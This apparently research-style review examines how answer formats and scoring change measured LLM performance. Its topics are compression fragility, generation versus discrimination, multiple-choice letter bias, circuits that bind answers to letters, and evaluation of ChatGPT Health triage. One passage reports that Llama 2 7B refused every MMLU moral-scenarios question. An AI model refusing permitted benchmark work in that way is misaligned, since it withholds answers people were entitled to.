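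The tasks failed in nearly the same order under all four kinds of random damage, with a median correlation of 0.90 within a model. This calls for caution in localization, where researchers often infer what a component did by removing it and seeing what fails. If fact recall in JSON fails first after almost any damage, its failure after the removal of layer 12 is little evidence of what layer 12 did. Damage confined to particular components may still be informative, and Wang and Bagci cite work in which the deficit did depend on which components were damaged. The order they found held only for short answers, and long reasoning, coding and instruction-following tasks did not reliably keep their places in it.

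### Template errors and lost content

Part of the extra fragility of JSON and TWICE comes from the scoring. *Strict scoring* gives credit only if the output has the right content in exactly the right template. *Content-only scoring* gives credit whenever the output contains the right answer.

Suppose a model in the TWICE format names 90 of 100 capitals correctly. After compression it still names 80, but in 50 of those outputs it writes the capital only once or leaves out the comma, so its strict score falls to 30. Of the 60 lost points, 50 come from formatting errors and 10 from capitals the model no longer produces. Someone who saw only the strict scores would wrongly conclude that compression had erased 60 facts.

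At intermediate damage, 83% of TWICE errors broke the template, and 79% of those outputs still contained the correct answer, so about two thirds of all TWICE errors were correct answers in a broken template. Only 0.2% of ANSWER errors broke a template. When a damaged model failed an item in TWICE, it answered the same item correctly in ANSWER 69% of the time. Scoring only the content reduced the TWICE exponent from 8 times the CHOOSE exponent to 1.93 times, and the JSON exponent from 2.5 times to 1.64 times. The ANSWER exponent fell only from 1.5 times to 1.45 times, so writing an answer is more fragile than choosing one even without a template.

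These numbers make template and content look easier to separate than they are. In another breakdown by Wang and Bagci, 54% of TWICE errors keep the template but have wrong parts, which fits the 83% only if an output like "Canberra, Sydney" counts as breaking the template. Content-only scoring would accept that output because it contains the right city. A template can also disrupt how the model computes the answer. In an early trial, an undamaged Mistral-7B gave the right sum for only 25% of two-number additions when it had to write the result twice. Wang and Bagci cannot explain why TWICE fails before JSON, whose template has more tokens to get right, and the four explanations they registered in advance did not account for it.

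In function calling, a model writes a function's name and arguments in JSON so that another program can run it, for example to look up the weather in Oslo. In four models, 68% of the errors caused by damage were format failures, and 77% of those had the right function and arguments. Strict scoring made the task look 2.3 times as fragile as content-only scoring did. The strict score is still the right one for a developer whose program will crash on a missing bracket, but it is misleading as evidence that the model can no longer identify the right function.

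### Models that write better than they choose

West and colleagues (2023) found the opposite pattern in *The Generative AI Paradox*. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on writing and choosing versions of 13 language tasks, such as writing a summary and picking the right summary from a list. On 10 of the 13, at least one model did better than people at writing but worse at choosing. They claim that a person who writes as well as GPT-4 would be expected to choose better than it does. This can be true even if a model scores no higher at writing than at choosing.

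GPT-4 picked the right news summary 100% of the time when the alternatives were off topic, but only 19% when they were subtly wrong. Hu and Frank attribute the conflict with their own results to these hard alternatives. That explanation may be right for summaries and one dialogue task, but West and colleagues built hard alternatives only for those two.

Scoring also differed. Human raters accepted any written response they judged correct, whereas a choice counted only if it matched the reference answer. When a task has many acceptable answers, as summarization does, this scoring makes it easier to get credit for writing an answer than for choosing one.

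*The Generative AI Paradox on Evaluation* (2024) describes a related failure in which GPT-4 answers a question correctly and then misjudges the same answer when asked to evaluate it.

In *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) scored writing and choosing on the same set of answers. They had each model write several answers to a question, then asked it to pick the best by number. The generation score was the score of a randomly selected answer, and the discrimination score was that of the answer the model picked. In 54 of 56 experiments, the discrimination score was not significantly higher than the generation score. Most differences were small, but on trivia questions Llama-2 7B scored 37% for generation and 20% for discrimination.

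In this design, a model that picks at random gets exactly the generation score. A difference of zero therefore means that the model cannot tell its better answers from its worse ones, not that it is equally good at two separate skills. Choosing also adds little when all of a model's answers are right or all are wrong. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, could not improve much on its 93.6% in arithmetic word problems.

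When Jiang and colleagues replaced the wrong options in trivia questions with correct answers to other questions, the models did much better at choosing an answer than at writing one. The questions and models were the same, but the wrong options were easier to reject.

Small models may have particular trouble recognizing good work on longer tasks. *Blind Spots* (2026) compared small and leading models on command-line tasks. Repeated attempts brought the small models closer to the leading ones at finding a solution, but they remained much worse at picking out the successful attempts from the same pool. This fits poorly with a general rule that choosing an answer is easier than producing one for a small model. *UQ* (2025) similarly found that, on very hard questions, the ability to check answers grows faster with a model's overall capability than the ability to produce them, although the trend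 became noisier with more models.

With simple facts, too, models do better at recognition than production. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it, and later training on other material damaged production more than confirmation. But when further training changed a fact, the models produced the new answer while still confirming both the old and the new one. A model may therefore pass a recognition test merely because an answer looks familiar.

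### What decides the direction

| Study | How the model chooses | The wrong options | What came out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and Frank | researcher compares probabilities | a few fixed answers | choosing, most clearly in small models |
| Wang and Bagci | researcher compares probabilities | one to four other candidates | choosing survives more damage |
| West and colleagues | model selects from a list | some wrong in subtle ways | writing, relative to people |
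| Jiang and colleagues | model outputs a number | its own wrong answers | neither, in most tests |
| Davidson and colleagues | model accepts or rejects one answer | a plausible false answer | recognizing |

The difficulty of the wrong options probably decides whether a model does better at choosing an answer or writing one. Harder options took GPT-4 from perfect to very poor at picking summaries, and easier ones led to much higher scores for choosing than for writing in the trivia test by Jiang and colleagues. By contrast, showing three Llama-2 models more examples of the choosing task barely changed their trivia results. A model's own wrong answers are especially hard for it to reject, because it wrote them after assigning them high probability. Davidson and colleagues make the same point with the capital of France, for which "Banana" is easier to reject than "London".

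Chance correction can reverse a close result. When Wang and Bagci reran their analysis with chance set to zero for all written answers, CHOOSE outlasted ANSWER in only five of the eight models, short of the seven they had required in advance. Many of the written answers were option letters, which a model can guess. If accuracy on a four-option test falls from 85% to 40%, the model keeps 25% of its above-chance accuracy when chance is set to 25%, but 47% when chance is set to zero. Setting chance to zero therefore makes writing look more robust than it is. The usual correction may make it look less robust than it is, because a badly damaged model can stop writing letters and score below chance.

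Correcting for chance can also change which benchmark shows the larger drop. Wang and Bagci recomputed the results of an earlier study in which long prompts lowered Mistral-7B's score by 34 points on written arithmetic problems and 20 points on a multiple-choice knowledge test. After they corrected for chance, the score had fallen by 48% on the arithmetic and 70% on the knowledge test.

Strict scoring exaggerates the advantage of choosing without creating it. With content-only scoring, CHOOSE still outlasted ANSWER in all eight models.

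The studies also define choosing differently. In some, the researcher selects an answer by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the candidates. In others, the model must select an answer from a numbered list and output its label. Jiang and colleagues got similar results when the model rated each answer separately, which suggests that labels were not the whole problem. But they did not compare the candidates' probabilities, so their experiments cannot show whether the model already favored the better answer.

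## Multiple-choice letters: picking the answer against naming its letter

A wrong letter can mean that the model picked the wrong option, or that it picked the right option but failed to match it to its letter. Some models also favor certain letters regardless of what the options contain.

### Letter habits and position habits

In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models on three benchmarks, including MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. In an MMLU sample where each letter was correct equally often, Llama-30B chose A 35% of the time and D 16%. Moving every correct answer to A raised its accuracy from 53% to 68%, and moving them all to D lowered it to 41%. With the correct answers at A, it beat GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had led by 14 points in the original order.

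Newer models show the same effect, usually more weakly. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, placed the correct MMLU answer at each letter in turn for eight models. The table shows the percentage-point gap between each model's best and worst letters.

| Model | Letter at once | Letter at once, after five examples | Step-by-step reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
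| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased, but Qwen3-235B had a larger average gap than Qwen3-32B. The gap also depends on language. GPT-5.2 had a gap of 21 points in Chinese, even with step-by-step reasoning. In DeepSeek-V3.2, a mode that writes out long reasoning before answering reduced the bias further.

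These gaps don't show whether a model favors a letter or a position in the list, because A normally comes first and D last. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a question-answering system that chose D on 22 of 50 questions, which could reflect a preference for D or for the last option. Separating the two requires changing the labels as well as the order.

| Change to the prompt | A preference for the letter D predicts | A preference for the last place predicts |
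|---|---|---|
| Move the texts, keep A to D in order | D | D |
| Shuffle the labels | D, wherever it stands | the last option, whatever its label |
| Remove the labels | no preference | the last option |

Zheng and colleagues ran the last two tests. They calculated a model's accuracy separately for questions with each of the four correct letters, and measured bias as the standard deviation of those accuracies. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU this was 5.5 with normal labels, 5.1 with shuffled labels and 1.0 with no labels, so they attribute most of the bias to the letters. But without labels the model has to write out the option's text, and this change in answer format may account for part of the improvement. Some other models still showed a clear bias without labels.

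More recent evidence suggests that models favor or avoid options because of their position. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, gave models questions from a Ukrainian exam for judges, and their tendency to avoid the first option hardly changed when he relabeled the options with Cyrillic letters or digits. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models choosing from long lists favored early candidates even when the numbering ran backwards. Models seem to have both label and position preferences, and which is stronger depends on the model and the task.

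### The permutation test

In a *permutation test*, the model answers the same question several times, with the option texts moved to different letters each time. If it outputs A every time, it is following the label or the position, but if it always outputs whichever letter is assigned to "yellow", it is following the content.

Many models do some of both. To estimate the preference for content, Zheng and colleagues average the probability of each option over n orders, chosen so that every text appears once with every letter:

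P(option) = (1/n) Σ P(the option's letter in order k).

In an invented example, a model is asked what color a banana is and given two options, "yellow" and "grey". It prefers A to B by 0.7 to 0.3 and "yellow" to "grey" by 0.6 to 0.4, and its output is proportional to the product of the two preferences. With "yellow" at A, the products are 0.42 for A and 0.12 for B, so A gets a probability of 0.78. With "yellow" at B, they are 0.28 for A and 0.18 for B, so A still wins with 0.61. The model answers A both times and gets one of the two right, which looks like guessing. But averaged over both orders, "yellow" gets 0.58 and "grey" 0.42. The model favors the correct content, but its stronger preference for the letter A determines its answer.

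The letter preference can be recovered similarly, by averaging the logarithms of each letter's probability over the two orders. This cancels the content preference, and converting back to probabilities gives 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. Zheng and colleagues estimate the letter preference this way from a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and remove it from the rest. The method assumes that the letter and content preferences are independent, so it would fail for a model that favors A only when it is unsure of the content.

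In a related check, Ovcharov places the correct answer at A, B, C and D in turn. If a model's choices don't depend on content, its accuracies at the four letters must add up to 100%, for an average of 25%. Llama 3.1 8B answered A on 92% of his items, which can look like knowledge when A is correct more often than the other letters. Rotating the correct answer removes that advantage.

An average above 25% shows that the model responds to the options' content, but it may not need the question. Ovcharov dropped the items that Claude Haiku 4.5 could guess from the options alone, yet GPT-5.6, also shown only the options, still answered 51.5% of the remaining 8,128 correctly. A model can therefore pass the permutation test by recognizing which option sounds like real law.

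### When the first letter differs from the written answer

Scoring a multiple-choice question by the option letter the model is most likely to output first assumes that the reply starts with a letter. A chat model may begin with "Sure" and name its choice later. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the most probable first option letter with the written answer in six instruction-tuned models. On MMLU, the two disagreed on 51% of questions for Llama 2 7B and on 9% for Mixtral. Llama 2 7B's accuracy was 41% when scored by its written answers and 35% when scored by its first letters.

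The prompt can influence a model's most probable first letter more than its written answer. When Wang and colleagues gave Llama 2 70B opinion questions with a template that ended in "Answer: C", C was the most probable first letter about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when they only told the model to start with a letter. Its written answers were spread more evenly.

Some disagreements come from refusals. Llama 2 7B refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios subject, although its letter probabilities still yielded an answer to each. For these questions, the written score better reflects what a user would see, while the letter score may be closer to what the model can work out.

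A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), found a larger gap in Gemma 7B, which scored 30% by first token and 51% by written answer. Gemma usually starts with "Answer:", so its letter is the third token. Reading the probabilities at that token helped slightly, but the written answers still changed less when the order of the options changed. Mistral 7B's written answers showed no such advantage, and they disagreed with its first-token answers on only 10% of questions.

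This also affects work on a model's internals. If the model would begin its answer with "Sure", a patching experiment that measures the probabilities of the answer letters at the first token explains a choice the model might never output. Researchers should first check that the most likely letter at that position matches the written answer.

### How Chinchilla finds the letter

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for the components that produce the answer letter in Chinchilla, a closed Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter version scored 26% on MMLU, about chance, when its answers were read from the letters, and 32% when they were read from the probabilities of the option texts. The large model scored 68% with letters and 65% with option texts.

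The small gap in the 7B model suggests it had some knowledge it could not express as a letter. To test this with a task that needs no factual knowledge, Lieberum and colleagues asked which of four options matched a given string, such as "concent". The 7B model still performed at chance. It divided its probability about evenly among the four letters, so it could follow the answer format but not identify the correct letter.

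In the 70B Chinchilla model, 45 of more than 5,000 attention heads and MLP blocks accounted for 80% of the positive direct contributions to the correct letter's logit relative to the other letters. Patching all 45 together recovered most of the model's performance on the six MMLU topics tested, which were chosen because Chinchilla did well on them.

An attention head compares a *query* from the current position with a *key* at each earlier position, and copies information from the positions that match. Two groups of heads appear to do most of the work of finding the letter:

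- *Content gatherers* attend from the decision token to the end of the correct option's text and bring back information about which option it is. The most prominent is in layer 24 of 80.
- *Correct letter heads* use that information in their queries. They attend to the matching letter in the list and raise its logit. The one with the largest direct effect is in layer 40.

The model needs both because each letter comes before its text. A transformer of this kind cannot attend to later tokens, so the state at "B" contains no information about whether B's text is right. Other heads attended mostly to one fixed letter regardless of which answer was correct, so they cannot find the correct letter on their own.

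Lieberum and colleagues then changed the labels to see what the correct letter heads respond to. The heads' matching seems to depend partly on an option's place in the list and partly on the letters A to D themselves. With random capital letters, a simplified version of the matching step worked only partially. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla did the task badly, and the correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing. An informal check suggested that the information at the number positions was intact but that the heads hardly attended to it. This is one of the few failures caused by format that have a proposed location, the step that looks up the label.

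### Layer 24 and the late switch in open models

Wiegreffe and colleagues studied three smaller open models: Olmo 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. When they moved the correct option to another letter and patched the decision token in Olmo, patches before layer 22 left the answer unchanged, and the patch at layer 24 switched it to the other letter. Layer 24 did this for both the color questions and HellaSwag, a benchmark that asks for the most sensible continuation of a short text. Most of the effect came from one attention head.

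In the later layers, the MLP blocks raised the logits of all four letters together, while attention heads in layers 26, 27 and 29 increased the correct letter's lead over the others.

Unusual labels added a step. When the options were labeled Q, Z, R and X, the middle layers of Olmo and Qwen first favored A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt. Olmo switched abruptly to the right symbols at layer 29 and Qwen at layer 23. This did not happen with the labels 1 to 4. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest this late switching could explain why some models do poorly with unfamiliar labels. A model that did not complete the switch would favor a letter that wasn't among the options, even if it had chosen the right answer.

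### The color-copying control

Every model answers the same researchers' color questions perfectly when it may write the color, so these questions can help distinguish a failure to bind answers to letters from missing knowledge. A model that scores near chance on them with lettered options can't be missing the knowledge, so its low score on a harder lettered benchmark is weak evidence that it lacks knowledge there. Many of the tested models do well on the lettered color questions but poorly on the benchmark, which makes the benchmark's content the more likely cause of their low scores.

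Running the control at different points in training can also show when a model learns the format. The Olmo 7B base model went from near chance to near 100% on lettered colors between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, while still doing poorly on the harder benchmarks. A researcher with only the benchmark scores could easily have missed that the model had just learned the format.

A model may fail on the colors because it can't look up the letter or because it strongly favors one letter. Wiegreffe and colleagues averaged over all four positions of the correct answer, so a model that always answers A scores 25%, the same as one that guesses. Separate scores for each position distinguish the two, because the model that always answers A gets 100% when the correct answer is at A and 0% elsewhere, while the one that guesses gets about 25% everywhere.

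Passing the color task is also limited evidence that a model can link answers to their letters, because the right color appears in the question and the wrong ones are random. Even at the end of its training, the Olmo base model separated the letters less clearly on harder datasets than on colors, including when it was right. A model that can link an answer to its letter when one option is obviously correct may not be able to when it only slightly prefers one option.

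### Choosing the option before its letter

In the models Wong and colleagues studied, a probe could identify the winning option at the line break after the last option. With the usual labels, the probe may be reading either the option's letter or its position, because "A" is always the first option.

Wong and colleagues separated the two by shuffling the labels while leaving the answer texts in place, without retraining the probe. For example, in the list "C. white, A. grey, D. black, B. brown", the correct answer, "white", comes first but has the letter C.

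| Where they read the state | Probe scored on the winner's place | Probe scored on the winner's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Line break after the last option | accurate in middle layers | fails in every layer |
| Just before the letter | fails | accurate in late layers |

The state after the options therefore encodes which option the model chose, and the letter appears later. This is the main evidence that the model works in two stages, first choosing an option and then binding it to its letter.

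A second set of probes used the model's activations at the line break after each option to predict whether that option was correct. Wong and colleagues trained these probes on elementary and middle-school science questions, then applied them unchanged to color questions of the form "This object is white. What color is this object?" The probes from the middle layers on identified the correct option every time.

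To test whether the models use this signal, the researchers copied only the part of the state that the probe reads. Suppose the correct answer, "white", has the letter A in one prompt and D in the other, where A is "brown". Copying the signal from A in the first prompt to A in the second marks "brown" as correct. This moved the output toward A, with a recovery of 0.87 in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 0.45 in Qwen3-8B. When the researchers had moved the texts instead of the letters, recovery was 0.75 and 0.38, respectively.

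Copying the signal between options with the same text gave recoveries near or below zero. Wong and colleagues infer that the signal is tied to the symbol more than to the content. A simpler explanation is that "white" is correct in both prompts, so copying its signal marks as correct an option the model already treats as correct. The positive results are more informative because they show that a signal at an option's own line break can change which letter the model outputs later.

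They also suggest why patching the overall winner signal after the last option had almost no effect: the model may use the separate marks after each option instead.

### Why the last position gives a late date

A hypothetical 32-layer model marks the option "yellow" as correct by layer 14, at the line break after it. At layer 24, an attention head carries that information to the decision token. A researcher patches only the decision token, using a prompt in which "yellow" has a different letter.

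The patch changes the output only from layer 24 on. When it is applied earlier, the head at layer 24 still reads the unpatched line breaks and restores the original answer. This shows that the information has reached the decision token by layer 24, but the researcher might report that the model decides there, which is ten layers too late. If the model had picked the wrong option at layer 14, the error would also first appear at layer 24, and a repair there would miss its source.

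Chinchilla's content gatherers fit this pattern because they collect information about the correct option from the option's own text. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports something similar for a task where a model must recall which items belonged together. The information linking the items was at their own tokens in the middle layers and reached the last position through another token.

The evidence for an early choice is still weaker than the evidence for late arrival. Wiegreffe and colleagues replaced whole states and saw the answer change, whereas the probes of Wong and colleagues mainly show what a classifier can read. Wong and colleagues' successful patches at the option boundaries are more direct evidence for an early choice, but they cover only two models.

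### Logits against probabilities as the score for a patch

Researchers can score a patch by the change in the correct letter's logit, its logit lead over another letter, or its probability. The choice of score can change which components appear responsible. As an invented example, suppose a vocabulary contains only A, B, C, D and "The", with logits of 5, 3, 2, 2 and 6. The correct answer is A, and its probability is 0.25.

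| What the component does | Logit of A | Lead of A over B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises every token by 2 | +2 | no change | stays at 0.25 |
| Raises all four letters by 2 | +2 | no change | rises to 0.62 |
| Raises only A by 2 | +2 | +2 | rises to 0.71 |
| Lowers only B by 2 | no change | +2 | rises to 0.26 |

The second component makes a letter more likely but doesn't help the model choose among the letters. It looks almost as important as the third, which does, when importance is measured by probability. The fourth helps the model reject a wrong answer, but it changes the probability so little that a researcher could miss it.

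In Olmo, layer 31 raises the logits of all tokens without changing the probabilities. The MLP blocks raise the logits of all four answer letters, so their contribution looks larger when measured by the correct letter's logit than by its lead over the other letters. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore report both logits and probabilities.

Lieberum and colleagues subtracted the average logit of the four letters, which removes the effect of any component that raises all four equally. This suited their question of how the model picks the right letter. They note that it leaves out components that determine that the answer should be a letter at all, several of which they had seen during early exploration. A study of format effects would need to include those components.

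Wong and colleagues scored recovery by the logit of a single letter, as in the first column. Some of their recoveries exceed 1, which they interpret as the patch overshooting. With this score, a rise in all the logits could also cause part of the excess.

### Small models, easy questions and correct answers

The open models in these patching experiments have between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. Chinchilla is larger, but it is old and closed to outside researchers. The questions are also easy for the models, or come from topics chosen because the model does well on them. Layer numbers and even the order of the steps could differ in a larger model or on questions where several options are plausible.

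In all of these experiments, the model also has to give the letter immediately. If a model writes out its reasoning first, it may name the correct option long before it gives the final letter. The last token of the prompt is then no longer the obvious place to look for the decision, and nobody has shown that the same heads still find the letter.

The focus on correct answers is a more serious problem for diagnosing failures. Wong and colleagues describe the target of their probes both as the correct option and as the option the model selects. These differ only when the model is wrong, so only then could a probe show whether the model had picked the right option but named the wrong letter. That test would need a set of wrong answers, shuffled labels, and patches at the option boundaries as well as at the decision token.

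## Emergency triage: how the answer format moves the measured error rate

Multiple-choice benchmarks usually have one correct option per question, but medical advice is harder to fit into that form. For example, a doctor may tell a patient to come in today but to go straight to the emergency department if their breathing gets worse, and no letter on a four-point scale means exactly that. A model that must answer with a letter has to pick the option closest to its advice. When free text is allowed, whoever scores the answer picks the closest option instead.

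### The 51.6% rate

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) began testing its *triage*, the judgment of how urgently a patient needs care. They reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Nature Medicine) that it *under-triaged* 51.6% of emergencies, meaning it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed.

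The researchers wrote two versions of each of 30 clinical scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added objective data, such as lab results and vital signs. They tested each of the 60 vignettes in 16 variants, which differed in the patient's race and gender, whether someone had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care. This produced 960 responses. Three physicians set the correct level of urgency for each vignette, and for half of the vignettes they accepted two adjacent levels.

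Every prompt ended with the same template. ChatGPT Health had to write an explanation of at most 150 words, choose one letter, and state its confidence as a percentage. The letters were:

- A: monitor at home
- B: make an appointment with a doctor in the coming weeks
- C: have a doctor look at it within 24–48 hours
- D: leave for the emergency room now

The template also told the model to use only the information in the message and to pick a letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

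Only four vignettes had D as the single correct answer, two about an asthma attack and two about diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood. Each vignette had 16 variants, and ChatGPT Health answered C instead of D in 33 of the 64 responses, which gives the 51.6%. The sample is effectively smaller than 64 because the variants of each vignette describe the same illness and, as a reviewer pointed out, mostly did not affect the answer.

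Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. If the physicians had accepted C as well as D for asthma, as they did for suspected appendicitis, only DKA would have remained in the emergency group, and the error rate would have been 5 out of 32, or 16%. Ramaswamy and colleagues later tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, and ChatGPT Health chose D in all 128 responses. Adding these to the original 64 would lower the error rate to 17%. The researchers concluded that the system recognizes classic emergencies but fails when the danger lies in the illness's likely progression.

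In another comment, a reviewer suggested letting the model answer freely and then mapping its answers to the four levels. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied in the published peer review file that they had tried no other prompts and had chosen letters deliberately, because letters are reproducible and leave less room for interpretation afterwards. They added to the paper's limitations that open-ended answers might contain more hedged advice. They also argued that 51.6% is probably a lower bound, because real patients write less complete messages.

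### One asthma case, with and without letters

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the error rate depends on the answer format. They first gave 17 new scenarios, written by language models under a physician's direction, to five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Accuracy was 6.4 percentage points higher when the models answered patient-style messages freely than when they answered under constraints like those in the original template.

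The largest effect came from a single asthma case, which each model answered up to 25 times per format. The table shows how often the models correctly recommended emergency care.

| Model | Forced letter | Free text | Full template |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 16% | 100% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24% | 100% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

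The study also changed one constraint at a time on a small set of asthma and DKA prompts to determine which one mattered. Limiting the model to the information in the message, forbidding questions and capping the length made little difference. GPT-5.2 got 5 of 10 right under each of these constraints, and 10 of 10 when answering in free text.

However, the letter format alone does not cause the asthma failure. When the message was minimal and had no objective measurements, each of the five models chose the emergency letter in all five runs. With a fuller patient-style message, Claude Opus 4.6 never chose it in five runs, despite its perfect scores in the table.

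The ranking of the models also changed with the vignette. With the original template, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care on all 16 variants of the symptom-only asthma vignette by Ramaswamy and colleagues, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so on only 7. On the symptom-only DKA vignette, Opus recommended emergency care in all 8 variants without a reassuring remark from friends or family, but in only 1 of the 8 with one. The asthma table therefore does not show which models can triage when they answer with a letter.

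### Four conditions on the original vignettes

In their second study, Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave six models the reference version of each of the original 60 vignettes. They also rewrote each vignette as a message a patient might send, keeping the medical facts. A physician checked the rewrites, and the researchers replaced eight before testing four conditions.

| Condition | Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy |
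|---|---|---|---|
| Exact template | original | explanation, letter and confidence | 81.8% |
| Template removed | original | free text | 80.6% |
| Patient message | rewritten | free text | 78.7% |
| Patient message with forced letter | rewritten | one letter, no explanation | 84.4% |

This time free text did slightly worse than the template, scoring 78.7% compared with 81.8%. The difference is statistically significant, but the comparison changes both the wording and the form of the answer. The other conditions help to separate the two.

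Removing the template leaves the description of the case unchanged, so this comparison isolates the effect of the template's instructions. Removing it lowered overall accuracy by only 0.8 points, from 81.4% to 80.6%. The models answered the prompts without the template once instead of twice, and 81.4% is the matching score for the exact template.

The two patient-message conditions use the same message and differ only in the form of the answer. Requiring a letter instead of free text raised accuracy by 5.7 points. In 68 pairs of answers only the letter was correct, and in 22 only the free text was. Four of the six models gained between 4 and 13 points with the letter format, while the two Gemini models changed by less than two.

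Comparing the two free-text conditions isolates the wording, which lowered accuracy by about two points. The two letter conditions differ in more than wording, because the exact template requires an explanation before the letter and the one-letter instruction forbids one. The patient message scored higher there, 84.4% against 81.8%, but the gain could come from the wording, the missing explanation or both.

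The deficit appears only when the models answer patient-language messages in free text. They are unlikely to have trouble understanding patients' language, since they did best of all on the same messages when forced to answer with a letter. A researcher who tested only the exact template and the free-text patient message might conclude that patients' language was the problem.

### Turning free text into a letter

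Fraile Navarro and colleagues scored the free-text answers by having two language models assign each one of the four letters. The models had to score the main recommendation and ignore any contingencies. They assigned different letters to 11.5% of the answers.

In free-text answers to the symptom-only DKA vignette, the models typically wrote that the symptoms looked like DKA. They advised the patient to check glucose and ketones now, see someone today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or checking was impossible. The judges often scored this as C, a miss, although C means being seen within 24–48 hours and the models had advised being seen today. When the same message required a letter, the models chose D in all 12 runs.

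The table below shows how many answers counted as D on the four emergency vignettes. Where the two judges differed, it gives both counts.

| Vignette | ChatGPT Health, original study | Exact template | Template removed | Patient message | Patient message, forced letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKA, with data | 11 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| DKA, symptoms only | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 1 or 5 of 6 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
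| Asthma, with data | 3 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 5 or 6 of 6 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 1 of 16 | 4 of 12 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Under-triage rate | 51.6% | 16.7% | 35.4% | 50.0% | 20.8% |

Without the template, one judge found an emergency recommendation in one of the six symptom-only DKA answers, and the other judge found it in five of the same six. Across all four vignettes in that condition, the under-triage rate is 46% according to one judge and 25% according to the other, although both scored the same answers.

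Removing the template also roughly doubled the under-triage rate on these vignettes but hardly changed accuracy on the full set of 60. The under-triage rate without the template is based on only 24 answers, but even a large change in so few vignettes would barely show in an overall accuracy score.

All the misses in the patient-message condition were Cs, and no judge scored any of these answers as A or B. Whether C is a mistake depends on the patient. Under the models' advice, someone with DKA who can't check their ketones should go to the emergency department, while someone with normal readings could see a doctor that day. The scale has no level between "now" and "within 24–48 hours", and no way to record advice that depends on a reading.

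Using keyword searches, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that 60% of the 720 answers to patient messages gave conditional advice, which made more urgent care depend on information the model did not have, and that 37% asked the patient a direct question. Conditional advice was equally common when they removed the template from the original wording, so the patient-style language did not cause it. On the emergency vignettes, 34 of 48 answers were conditional.

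A physician who did not know the judges' scores then audited a sample with many hard cases and rated 20 of the 23 answers as safe. Two of them answered the symptom-only emergency vignettes, and the physician read both as C and considered C appropriate. In fewer than half of the follow-up cases, the physician's own choice of urgency fell within the range that Ramaswamy and colleagues had accepted. The judges had therefore often read the advice correctly, and the disagreement was about how urgent the case was.

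The audit is limited evidence against the original standard because it relied on one physician, a coauthor of the replication. The three physicians who set the original levels also coauthored their study, but they agreed closely with one another (a kappa of 0.90).

The way the vignettes were built adds to the uncertainty. The symptom-only vignettes left out the measurements but kept the correct answer from the full version. A patient with known type 1 diabetes would normally have a glucose reading at hand, so removing it creates an unusual case. In free text, the models scored 84.7% on vignettes with objective data and 72.6% on those without.

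The program that extracts a model's answer can also introduce errors. In a further trial, Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked the models to reason like a frontline clinician and end with one of four named levels. Their first script for extracting the level could not handle text formatting such as bold type, so some models appeared to recommend overly urgent care. After the researchers fixed the script, accuracy in a single run ranged from 66.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 90.0% for GPT-5.3 Instant. The compression experiments had a similar problem, because strict scoring counted correct answers in a broken template as errors.

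### Why the claim became weaker

The March 2026 version of the replication was titled *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure in the assessment of consumer health AI*. By October, "not model capability" had become "not only model capability", and "drives" had become "shapes measured". In the March version, which contained only the 17-scenario study, Fraile Navarro and colleagues claimed that natural interaction "rescues" triage. They now write that the 60-vignette study does not support this as a general claim.

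They give several reasons for the reversal. The new scenarios were sparser than the original ones, and the minimal messages left out measurements. The first study removed both the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation) and the answer format at once, so it could not separate their effects. Finally, judges had to convert long, conditional answers into letters, which lowered the free-text scores in the second study.

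Parts of the October version still attribute the under-triage rate to the measurement "rather than" to the models, which goes further than the results allow. ChatGPT Health gave its answers as letters, so misread free text cannot explain its 51.6% rate. On the asthma vignette with data, it chose D in only 3 of 16 responses, while the six other models, given the same template, chose D in all 12.

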